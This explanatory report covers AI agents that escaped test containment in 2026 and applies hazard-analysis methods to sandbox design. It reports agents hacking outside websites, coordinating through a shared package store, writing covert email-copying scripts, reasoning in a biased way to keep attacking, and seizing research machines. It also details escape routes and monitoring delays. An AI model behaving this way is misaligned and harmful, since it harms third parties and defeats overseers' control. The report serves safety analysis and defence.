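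A day later, OpenAI said its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The agents had read public information, and the company found no sign of a break-in. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported the same day that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the website of the Education Department's civil rights office. It later found similar failed attempts from May and June on Library and Archives Canada, but could not confidently link those to OpenAI.

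One case occurred outside cybersecurity testing. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form to say that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October and said it was changing the model's training.

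The evidence for the latest break-in attempt is weaker. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) is a second-hand account in Russian that relies on the security news site BleepingComputer. It reports that on 20 October about 40 agents run by a company called Trajectory Labs began probing the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that maintains a mathematics test. Trajectory Labs had deliberately set them an impossible task and told them never to stop. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and returned to the real one. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

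On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the company's guess that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in text. OpenAI says it is uncertain about this.

### Sorting the cases by cause

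Four causes recur in the better documented cases, and most cases have more than one of them.

| Cause | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| Misconfiguration | Anthropic's four incidents; OpenAI's and Meta's tests at Irregular; some of the task prompts at AISI |
| Unknown software flaw | OpenAI's package store; Hugging Face's servers |
| Exposed or weak credentials | Hugging Face; all three of the companies that Gemini hacked; some of Anthropic's incidents |
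| Mistaken belief that the target was simulated | Stated by Mythos 5 and by Anthropic's internal research model, though Anthropic now doubts how far it explains Mythos 5; unclear at AISI |

AISI's open connection was a deliberate choice, so it fits none of these. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

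Only the Hugging Face case depended on unknown software flaws. A careful check of the network before the tests would probably have found the open connection at Irregular, as Anthropic itself says, but it would not have found the flaws in OpenAI's store. Most of the incidents that Bouke reviewed involved an open route out, so this kind of failure may be more common than the kind that depends on unknown flaws.

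Credentials mattered mostly after the agents had left containment, when they gave the agents access to other people's systems. Neither OpenAI nor Google could have revoked these credentials, because they belonged to somebody else.

Opus 4.7 does not fit the fourth cause well, because its mistake was about what it was permitted to do. It recognised in all four runs that the company was real, and in two of them it reasoned that a real company must be part of the exercise.

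### What rates can be inferred

The published figures differ enormously. AISI saw unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Dividing the seven known runs by all 481 million transcripts gives about one in 69 million. The figures differ largely because the organisations counted different things. Anthropic's largest total includes training logs and many tests unrelated to hacking, in which a model had little reason to attack anything, while AISI gave every agent a hacking task and an open connection.

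A useful rate would cover only the runs in which an agent had a way out and got stuck on its task. AISI's figures come closest. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The true rate for Mythos 5 under those conditions would probably lie between 11% and 35% if the runs were independent, but they were not, because some agents picked up what earlier ones had left behind. AISI had also misconfigured the task in some runs so that it appeared to have no permitted solution.

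The same difficulty is worse in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the message board were a few per cent of them at most. But agents joined because others had already joined, so the 700 that took part in one attack are closer to a single event than to 700 independent ones.

Anthropic has since simulated a misconfigured test, whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope, to measure how often its models take severely harmful actions. Mythos 5 took such an action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was a simulation, so nobody knows how well their rate carries over to real targets.

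None of these rates applies to ordinary use. Most of the cases come from cybersecurity tests in which the developers had told the models to attack something and switched off safeguards that customers' copies have. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked the company's three main incidents.

The reported number of incidents is almost certainly too low. Disclosure was voluntary, and several cases became public through a newspaper, a prime minister or an outside laboratory. A developer that has not searched its records may have incidents it does not know about, and Anthropic missed an incident even though it did search. METR (2026) said a first scan of its own tests found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but the statement did not include the number of runs.

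Disclosure dates are weak evidence of whether containment failures are becoming more frequent. Nearly all the announcements came after 21 July because OpenAI's case prompted people to look, but the failures themselves go back at least to January.

### Configuration errors or warnings about the models

When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The models had been told that nothing they could reach was real. They used basic techniques against poorly protected systems and pursued only the flag. Anthropic also noted that the most recent of the three models stopped by itself once it recognised that a target was real.

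Much of the other evidence supports this view. A working network barrier would have prevented every incident at Irregular. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run on 27 June, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. Industry critics cited by the Associated Press blame many of the incidents on the companies' own security lapses.

Anthropic later withdrew its July claims about what the models believed, saying it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had written. By then, its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw each time. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown the same outputs one at a time without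 the preceding text, were much more likely to judge them real.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and described the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. Anthropic also became less encouraged by the internal research model's decision to stop. When researchers re-ran that model, it continued the attack in more than half of the runs, so the original decision may have been luck.

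Opus 4.7 did better in the same experiments. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. With that model, better instructions might have prevented much of the harm.

A mistaken belief cannot explain the Hugging Face case, and OpenAI does call the behaviour misaligned. OpenAI attributes the behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, a very persistent model, and messages that drew agents away from their goal. The word "rare" is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own chronology. Agents had used the store to get online in May, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI also reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the model probed forbidden infrastructure more as training went on. The model had earned rewards for some of this probing, which makes a model more likely to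 repeat it.

AISI's evidence falls between these cases. Its agents often believed the task had no permitted solution, which would push any persistent system towards forbidden ones. But in some runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic reviewed the main case in October and found it "very difficult to shift Mythos 5 away from the attack once it began", even after telling the model it was dealing with real developers.

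Configuration mostly explains why the models could get out, and their behaviour mostly explains why they did and kept going. Better configuration would have prevented most of the incidents of 2026, though probably not the one at Hugging Face, but it would not have changed the models' tendencies. The misalignment that investigators have documented is also fairly specific. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls it "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted by means the wisher never wanted. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents, and the agents at OpenAI went to extraordinary lengths to get a passing score.

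Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, went further, telling a conference in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening and that the escaped agents had come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI. OpenAI says the agents that seized its research computers on 19 July were in separate test runs, some on a different model, and played no part in the Hugging Face attack. They did gain administrator control of a cluster of research machines, which the company had to rebuild, but customer data and products were unaffected. OpenAI is the only source for how far this takeover went. If its account is accurate, the company regained control within days, so the incident does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control.

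## Does safety work rely too much on containment?

OpenAI could end its July 2026 incident because it still held the machines its agents ran on. Much current safety work assumes a developer in that position, and there is an argument that it assumes this too readily:

1. Many safety measures, such as testing before launch, monitoring, patching, retraining and shutdown, work only while the developer holds the system.
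2. Containment sometimes fails.
3. When it fails, the developer loses all those measures together.
4. Little work addresses what happens next.

If all four premises are true, safety work leaves a gap where the harm could be greatest.

### Which measures survive a release

How much control the developer loses depends on what has escaped. An agent may act on outside computers while still running on the developer's machines, as happened at Hugging Face, or a copy of the model's weights may run on machines the developer cannot reach.

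| Measure | Agent acts outside but runs on the developer's machines | Copy of the weights runs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Results still describe the model | Results hold until someone modifies the copy |
| Alignment training | Survives | Survives unless the new holder trains it away |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Survives | Survives until someone supplies the material |
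| Classifiers that block dangerous activity | Work if switched on | Lost |
| Monitoring | Covers the agent, but not what it leaves on other people's computers | Lost |
| Patching and retraining | Work | Reach only the developer's own copies |
| Revoking credentials | Works for the developer's own credentials | Works for the developer's own credentials |
| Shutdown | Works once somebody notices | Lost |
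| Logs from before the release | Survive | Survive |

Alignment training changes a model's weights, so a stolen or escaped copy keeps it, though it may not last long. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, a release of weights may let others remove any safeguards trained into the model or deployed with it. A thief would have good reason to remove them. If a model copied itself out, there might be nobody to retrain it, in which case its alignment training would stay as good or as bad as it was.

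Test results are still useful after a model leaks. A response team that knows the model can find unknown software flaws can plan for that instead of guessing, although nobody can repeat the tests on a copy that a stranger has modified.

An older list of methods divides in much the same way. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarises eight methods that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for controlling a superintelligence. Confinement, rewards that humans control, and tripwires that shut the system down all depend on people keeping control of it. Four others act on the system's goals and would stay with it if it escaped. The last, deliberately giving the system poor hardware or data, would only partly survive an escape, because a copy could move to better hardware.

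Monitoring, patching, retraining and shutdown do rely on containment, because a developer can't count on them once the weights are elsewhere. Testing relies on it less, and alignment training is an exception.

### Whether the measures fail together

The incidents of 2026 leave little doubt that containment sometimes fails, but they are weaker evidence that other safety measures fail with it. At OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, agents reached outside systems, but their weights stayed in place and the testers could still end the test. A developer loses nearly all its safety measures only when the weights leave its control. The LLaMA leak is the clear precedent for that, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights. The evidence is therefore stronger for failures that leave most of the developer's measures in place than for failures that remove them.

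Late detection makes the two situations more alike, because a developer cannot use a shutdown it does not know it needs. For nine days in July, OpenAI did not know that it needed a shutdown.

If weights do leak, the third premise holds almost by definition. A developer can monitor, patch, retrain or shut down only a system it holds, so it loses all four protections at once on any copy that escapes.

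### What the laboratories' frameworks provide for

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a framework for managing severe risks. All three mainly cover when a model becomes dangerous and what the company must do before continuing to develop or deploy it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) pairs capability levels with protective measures. For models that could help make biological weapons, these include classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the weights. For models that might sabotage the company's own work, Anthropic recommends some combination of restricted access, internal monitoring, and evidence that the models lack the ability or inclination to do so. Its eight governance commitments cover subjects such as staff complaints and outside review, but none concerns a system that has already left the company.

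Anthropic makes one promise that would help after a model is stolen. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, the company will identify the most worrying routes to an attack and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them early. These measures would work whether the attacker used a stolen copy or the commercial product.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more relevant, because loss of control is one of its four risk categories. A model reaches the top tier if, for example, it can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". But the tiers help OpenAI decide whether to deploy a model, and the company calls most of this part exploratory. OpenAI also has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In its public outline, teams assess an incident's severity, contain it, find the cause and report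 to the authorities where the law requires. The outline does not explain how they would contain a model running on machines outside OpenAI's control, though the internal plan may go further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company considers a model too dangerous to launch. A commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to capabilities at the highest level, "Critical". The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company began another rewrite in August 2026, after concluding that its next model, Astra, might have reached that level in cybersecurity.

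Google considers what would happen after a model got out, but mainly to decide how strong the barriers should be. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using a scale from RAND, a US research organisation. For models that greatly assist cyberattacks, it recommends a fairly low level even though well-resourced states might want to steal them, partly because society could respond to a theft with automated cyber-defence and "social adaptation". For models that could fully automate AI research, it recommends a much higher level because a theft could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against the consequences.

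Google also aims to share information with governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, which would be useful in an emergency. But the framework makes no one responsible for bringing about the adaptation that its cybersecurity recommendation partly depends on.

OpenAI's first changes after July also focused mainly on models that had not escaped. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Of these, only alignment would still affect a copy that had escaped.

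### What the literature provides

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, published in May 2026, Ross Gruetzemacher claims that the literature on loss of control "focuses almost exclusively on alignment and prevention". He did not count papers, and he was introducing his own framework to fill the gap. His background section also lists about ten works relevant to responding to loss of control, all dating from 2025 or 2026, by RAND, Apollo Research, the UK's Centre for Long-Term Resilience and others.

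His list could also include a framework by Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) for people who operate systems that contain AI. It covers routes to loss of control that range from a model rapidly copying itself out to a gradual loss of human influence. The size of the literature also depends on how loss of control is defined, and Apollo Research found that definitions vary widely.

There was much less work on this ten years earlier. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) mapped the events that would have to combine for a superintelligence to cause a global disaster. They noted that the rest of society might also take steps to contain such a system, but explicitly left those steps out of their model.

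Much of the newer work is frameworks and outlines, and basic questions remain open. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed five warning levels. At the last level, there is large-scale harm, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. The scale is designed for early warning, so it stops about where a response to an uncontained system would need to begin. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, December 2026) argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down after that summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect loss of control did not keep up.

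Gruetzemacher's claim is therefore fair about proportions, though "almost exclusively" was already a little out of date when he made it. The gap is widest for a copy of the weights running beyond the developer's reach.

### An aligned system outside the boundary

One reply to the whole argument is that containment hardly matters if the system is well behaved. Barrett and Baum's fault tree, a diagram of how events combine to cause an accident, partly supports this. In the diagram, a catastrophe requires both that containment fails and that the system's goals are unsafe, so either effective containment or safe goals would be enough to prevent it.

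An escape is evidence that a system's goals may be flawed. Suppose that 5% of a developer's agents have some serious flaw in their goals, and that a flawed agent has a 10% chance of escaping during a test, against 0.1% for a sound one. Of 100,000 agents, 5,000 are flawed and 500 of those escape, while 95 of the 95,000 sound agents do. About 84% of the escaped agents are flawed, compared with 5% of all the agents. The numbers are invented, but flawed agents will make up a larger share of the escaped group whenever they are more likely to escape.

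A leak differs from an escape because the model did nothing to cause it, and the model's goals may be sound. But a thief can retrain a stolen model, and even without retraining, a model that reliably follows instructions may follow the thief's. An escaped agent can also do damage without grand ambitions. The agents in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) were only doing test exercises. Better alignment is the most valuable entry in the table because it would reduce both the number of escapes and the harm from them. The other entries are still needed as long as developers cannot confirm that they have achieved better alignment.

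### Superintelligence and the limits of proof

A second objection is that planning for an uncontained system is pointless because a superintelligent one could not be stopped. This may be true of the most extreme systems, but OpenAI and AISI stopped their agents in 2026 by ordinary means, and systems of intermediate ability could get out long before a superintelligence exists. Gruetzemacher also thinks that security work done in advance could make it possible, though still extremely costly, to regain control in some otherwise hopeless cases.

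The objection also does little to support relying on containment, because a system that could defeat every response outside the boundary would probably be very hard to keep inside it.

Alfonseca and colleagues offer what looks like a mathematical version of this pessimism. Their proof builds on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can answer this correctly for every program and every input. The new proof shows that a perfect harm-checker would be such a procedure:

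1. Suppose a procedure called *Harm* exists. Given any program and its input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, in isolation, and then carries out an action that is certain to harm someone.
3. If *T* stops, the new program goes on to the harmful action. If *T* runs for ever, the new program never gets that far and harms nobody.
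4. *Harm*'s verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *T* stops. Since this would work for every *T* and *I*, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. So *Harm* cannot exist.

For example, suppose *T* searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one. Mathematicians have suspected since the eighteenth century that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. To decide whether the combined program is dangerous, *Harm* would have to determine whether such a number exists.

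Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on any input and that at least one operation available to it is harmful. From this they conclude that the containment problem is incomputable.

The proof is sound, but it uses an unusually strict definition of "containment". A machine counts as containable only if some strategy blocks it whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. An engineer can accept a barrier that also blocks harmless actions. If the number-searching program runs on a computer connected to nothing, it cannot carry out its harmful step, whether or not the claim about even numbers is true. As Lampson recognised, such isolation also makes the program less useful to its operator.

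The proof also concerns all programs at once, so it doesn't rule out proving that a particular program is safe. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge made this point in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Similarly, engineers have formally verified particular programs, including an operating system. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model is aligned, but argues that developers could build provably aligned systems from a finite set of proven operations. The paper also proposes requiring every system to stop within a finite number of steps.

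One of the examples in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* now counts against the paper's pessimism. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of a given size on a very simple computer. No general method can identify busy beavers. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote the paper, nobody knew whether the best known program with five internal states, which stops after 47,176,870 steps, was the busy beaver for its size. In 2024 an online collaboration proved that it was by working through the five-state programs, although the general problem remains unsolvable.

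Today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs, which weakens CSER's suggestion that engineers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. External limits, such as a cap on running time or no network connection, still apply to any program an agent writes. CSER also concedes that a complex program may be predictable in principle but still surprise everyone in practice.

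Alfonseca and colleagues allow for approximate solutions, but say that even the best checker would have an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. In an earlier draft, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), they observed that people run billions of programs without formal proof of safety, with enough confidence for practical purposes, but doubted that this confidence would carry over to superintelligence. The mathematics rules out a perfect general checker. Engineers still have to determine whether a particular sandbox will hold a particular model, and it may not.

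### Dividing the labour

Safety researchers divide up the work, so someone who studies how training shapes a model's goals can reasonably assume that the sandbox works, just as a brake designer can leave airbags to a colleague. On this view, the frameworks concentrate on prevention because that is the developers' job, while governments handle emergencies.

This arrangement makes sense if someone has taken on the other job. RAND finds that the industry's frameworks differ on how to escalate a risk, which makes it hard for a government to know when its part begins. RAND also warns that containment measures may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk, so the handover would have to be quick.

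When a model leaks or escapes, its developer can leave much of the response to others. But an outside response team would need to know within hours what the model can do, which credentials it held and what it did in earlier tests. The developer has that information and has to prepare it in advance.

### The price of better sandboxes

For the simplest faults, such as the open connection at Irregular, strengthening the sandbox surely takes less work than preparing for its failure.

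Further improvements take more computing power and time. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, required for its most capable training runs, increases the computing power those runs need by about 20%. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and kept many other research workloads paused until they could meet a tougher security standard. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) treats such measures as a growing cost of developing advanced AI.

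Better containment makes a response plan less valuable, but the plan can still be worth paying for. As a rough example, suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of a release that would cost society $10 billion, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. Better sandboxes that halve the chance save $100 million a year. A response plan that cuts the damage by 30% saves $60 million by itself, or $30 million once the better sandboxes are in place. The sandboxes take priority in this example, but the plan is still worth having if it costs $5 million a year.

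Developers also choose not to build the strongest containment they could. Google says that the benefits of higher security for its cyber-capable models would probably not outweigh the harm to innovation. That may be reasonable, but it means Google knowingly accepts some risk of theft, and a better sandbox for agents would not help if a model's weights were stolen.

### Planning and carelessness

People who feel protected sometimes take more risks. A laboratory with a good response plan might tolerate a weaker sandbox, or a manager might approve a dangerous test because a team is available to deal with the consequences.

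In its reasoning about cyber-capable models, Google already counts the hope that society will adapt as a reason against stronger security, which suggests that this worry is realistic. Google may have struck the right balance. But hoping that society will adapt is a poor substitute for security, and developers could reduce the danger by counting only defences that somebody has built and tested.

Confidence in containment can also make people careless. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June. If a written rule had required them to end the test after such an alert, the company would have lost only some research time.

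## Hazard analysis: finding the ways out in advance

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, made before it does. It can show developers that they need a rule for ending a test, for example, before they learn this from an incident. Chemical, nuclear and aviation engineers have relied on hazard analysis for decades, while AI developers have mostly used looser methods. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that AI developers' published safety frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasts, but describe no systematic way to identify hazards.

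The established methods differ mainly in where the analyst starts. A simplified test environment, loosely based on the one at OpenAI, shows how.

In this environment a developer runs many tests at once, each with an agent in its own container. The containers have no internet connection, but they can all contact one package store, which downloads software libraries from public sources. A monitoring program reads the logs and sends alerts to an on-call engineer, who can stop a run.

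### HAZOP: guide words for each flow

Engineers at the British chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A team of people who know the plant divides it into sections and writes down the intent of each flow, meaning what should move, where and how fast. The team then applies a standard set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "late", to each intent. Each combination that makes sense describes a deviation from the intent. For the ammonia tank, "more flow" means overfilling and "reverse flow" means ammonia running back up the supply pipe. The team looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, checks whether existing safeguards deal with it, and assigns someone to fix any gap.

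The same procedure works on flows of data:

| Intended flow | Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libraries go from the store to the containers | Reverse | An agent puts its own files into the store | Agents in separate runs can exchange messages |
| The store downloads from approved public sources | Other than | The store connects to a different address | An agent may reach the internet through it |
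| Containers send the store a modest number of requests | More | Thousands of agents send requests at once | The store fails and interrupts every test |
| The store's logs go to the monitor | No | The logs never arrive | Nobody sees what agents do in the store |
| Alerts go to the on-call engineer | Late | An alert arrives hours after the event | The agent has hours to act outside |

The "reverse" row is the easiest for a developer to overlook, because an engineer who inspected each container separately would find nothing wrong. The likely cause is a credential that lets containers write to the store as well as read from it. The team might recommend read-only credentials or a separate store for each run.

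HAZOP is good at finding deviations that nobody had thought of, because the guide words make the team consider each one. But the team usually examines deviations one at a time, so it can miss a combination of small faults that lets an agent out.

### Fault trees and event trees

Fault trees show how causes can combine to produce one bad outcome, called the top event. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised them in the early 1960s to study the launch system of the Minuteman missile. The analyst starts with the top event and works backwards through its causes, using an AND gate to join causes that must all occur and an OR gate to join causes that are each enough alone.

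For the test environment, the tree might grow like this:

1. The top event, *T*, is that an agent acts on an outside computer and nobody stops it in time.
2. *T* requires an agent that tries to get out (*U*), a route out, and a failure to stop the run. An AND gate joins them.
3. The route is either a mistake in the containers' network settings (*M*), or a store that is connected to the internet (*S*) and that the agent can misuse. The misuse requires a software flaw (*F*) or excessive permissions (*P*).
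4. The failure to stop the run means either that no alert arrived (*N*) or that an alert arrived and the engineer let the run go on (*L*).

Written as logic, the tree is:

*T = U and (M or (S and (F or P))) and (N or L)*

Multiplying this out gives six minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the top event. Two examples are *U*, *M* and *N*, and *U*, *S*, *F* and *L*. The store's internet connection, *S*, appears in four of the six. If staff disconnect the store and load libraries onto it themselves, all four are eliminated, whatever flaws the software contains. A perfect alarm would remove *N*, which would eliminate only three. The count doesn't reflect how likely each combination is, but it shows which single change eliminates the most combinations.

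After July 2026, OpenAI removed potentially vulnerable shared services from its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

The fault tree does not cover agents leaving messages in the store, because that is not part of its top event. An offline store could still carry messages between runs, and HAZOP revealed that problem immediately.

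An event tree runs forwards. It starts with one initiating event and branches at each barrier, according to whether the barrier works. Suppose an agent gains administrator rights over the store. The analyst asks whether an alert arrives, whether the engineer stops the run, and whether a firewall blocks the store's outgoing traffic. Without an alert the engineer has nothing to decide, so there are five endings:

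- An alert arrives and the engineer stops the run. Staff have to rebuild the store.
- The engineer ignores the alert, but the firewall holds. The agent can interfere with other tests.
- The engineer ignores the alert and the firewall fails. The agent gets out, though staff have a record that should help them trace it.
- No alert arrives, but the firewall holds. The agent controls the store and nobody knows.
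- No alert arrives and the firewall fails. The developer may first hear about it from the victim.

The last two endings differ only in whether the firewall holds, and the on-call engineer could not tell either one from a night when nothing happened. A fault tree for the escape would include only the endings in which the agent gets out, so it would omit the hidden takeover of the store.

Engineers often assign a probability to each branch. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that nobody can yet do this responsibly for loss of control. There is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, there are no catastrophic cases to count, and there is no mature test of a model's tendency to cause one.

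### The bow-tie diagram

A bow-tie diagram combines a simplified fault tree and event tree. The knot in the middle is the moment of release, here an agent reaching the internet. Lines connect the knot to each cause on the left and each consequence on the right, and the barriers are drawn on these lines.

On the left, the barriers prevent the release:

- A mistake in the network settings leads to the knot through an automatic check before every run.
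- A flaw in the store's software leads there through prompt patching and then a firewall.
- An over-generous credential leads there through a rule that access is read-only and then an expiry date.

On the right, the barriers limit the damage:

- The line from the knot to a break-in at another company passes through an alert, a stop order and a warning to that company.
- The line to a harmful file in a public library passes through an alert and then a request that the library remove the file.
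- The line to later agents reusing the same route passes through a routine wipe of the store between runs.

The diagram makes it easy to see when a developer has put nearly all its effort into the left half. It also shows what the right half depends on. In this example, the first two lines on the right do nothing until somebody notices the release, but the routine wipe works even if nobody notices. Neither tree shows this as directly, and a HAZOP table spreads this information over many rows.

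Carlucci and colleagues don't use fault trees, event trees or bow-ties in their own work. They argue that these methods trace an accident to parts that failed, so they overlook dangers that arise when working parts interact. The methods also assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. In the example, an analyst can draw "the engineer lets the run go on" as a failed barrier, but the diagram doesn't show why a competent engineer would do that.

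### STPA: unsafe decisions in a working organisation

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find how accidents could happen. In her view, a system is safe as long as it stays within certain constraints, and accidents happen when the people and machines responsible fail to keep it there. This can happen even when every component is working as designed. STPA has four stages.

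First, the analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will cause a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. In the test environment, one hazard is that a run continues while its agent can reach a machine outside the boundary. The analysts negate this hazard to get the constraint that no run may continue in that state.

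Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Managers set the rules for on-call staff and decide when testing resumes. The engineer controls the runs, and a platform team controls access to the store. Logs and alerts carry information back up the structure.

Third, they take each order in turn and consider four ways it could be unsafe:

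| Order | Not given | Given wrongly | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer stops a run | Alert received, run not stopped | The engineer stops harmless runs so often that colleagues distrust the alerts | The order comes after the agent has reached an outside machine | The run restarts before anyone has repaired the store |
| The platform team revokes access to the store | The run ends but its credentials still work | The team cuts off the monitor by mistake | Credentials stay valid until after the agent has shared them | Access returns automatically after an hour |
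| Managers resume testing | Safety tests stay on hold and faults in the next model go unnoticed | Testing resumes although nobody has found the route out | Testing resumes before the new monitoring works | The approval never expires, although the models change |

In the fourth stage, the analysts work out how each unsafe order could come about. For example, an engineer might receive an alert but not stop the run. The engineer's screen may show one misbehaving container without showing that it shares a store with a thousand others. Stopping a run at the weekend may require a manager's approval. Or managers may judge the on-call team by how much computing time it loses. In all of these cases the alarm worked, and the engineer may have followed every instruction.

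OpenAI's staff let a run continue after an alert on 27 June. Help Net Security reports that responding teams must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, so up to an hour could still pass before anyone pauses a run. OpenAI says its system halts further output from the model within 35 seconds of the order to stop. Faster shutdown equipment would therefore hardly reduce the delay, since nearly all of it comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

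### What analysts found when they applied STPA to AI

Mylius applied STPA to an agent that helps researchers inside an AI company and can use private code and the web. The analysis began with six losses and 18 hazards, then examined in detail the hazard of the agent sending secrets to outsiders. The unsafe actions it identified included staff delaying a shutdown after such an attempt. Mylius concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is a worked demonstration, which is weaker than a trial in which separate teams analyse the same system by different methods.

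Hazard analysis need not take much staff time. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. Finding the defects they identified at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) produced a broad table of prompts for analysts to use in the fourth stage. Each prompt links a feature of AI to a way control could fail. One describes an AI system that obeys a shutdown order only when the order does not interfere with its own goals. They expect timing and duration to be especially troublesome, because an AI system may act much faster than the person controlling it.

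Their table covers a simple setup in which people control a process that contains AI. It excludes interactions between agents, which is a serious omission for a shared package store, where the danger comes from agents in different runs helping one another.

Carlucci and colleagues combined STPA with two related methods. They modelled an imaginary but typical AI company that uses a coding agent internally, and based the model on what real companies have published.

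The first of the other methods, STECA, involves reading an organisation's published plans and recording what they leave out. It found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The plans described monitoring and access controls in some detail but did not specify who was responsible for several important actions, including pausing a system and reporting an incident. They also specified who could expand a system's deployment but not who could reduce it. The companies may have assigned these responsibilities without publishing them, but an outsider cannot check.

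STPA then identified a scenario in which a stop order arrives too late because the company's decision procedure is slow or the warning sits in a queue.

The remaining method, FRAM, looks for ways a well-designed system can wear down through ordinary use. Over some months, staff might grant exceptions to permissions, switch off alarms that have never caught anything, and leave the number of reviewers unchanged as the agents' output grows. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken the defences. A new model can also leave a gap in the monitoring overnight, because staff tuned it to the previous model. In the test environment, a store that passed its HAZOP in January might be unsafe by June even if no one made an obvious mistake.

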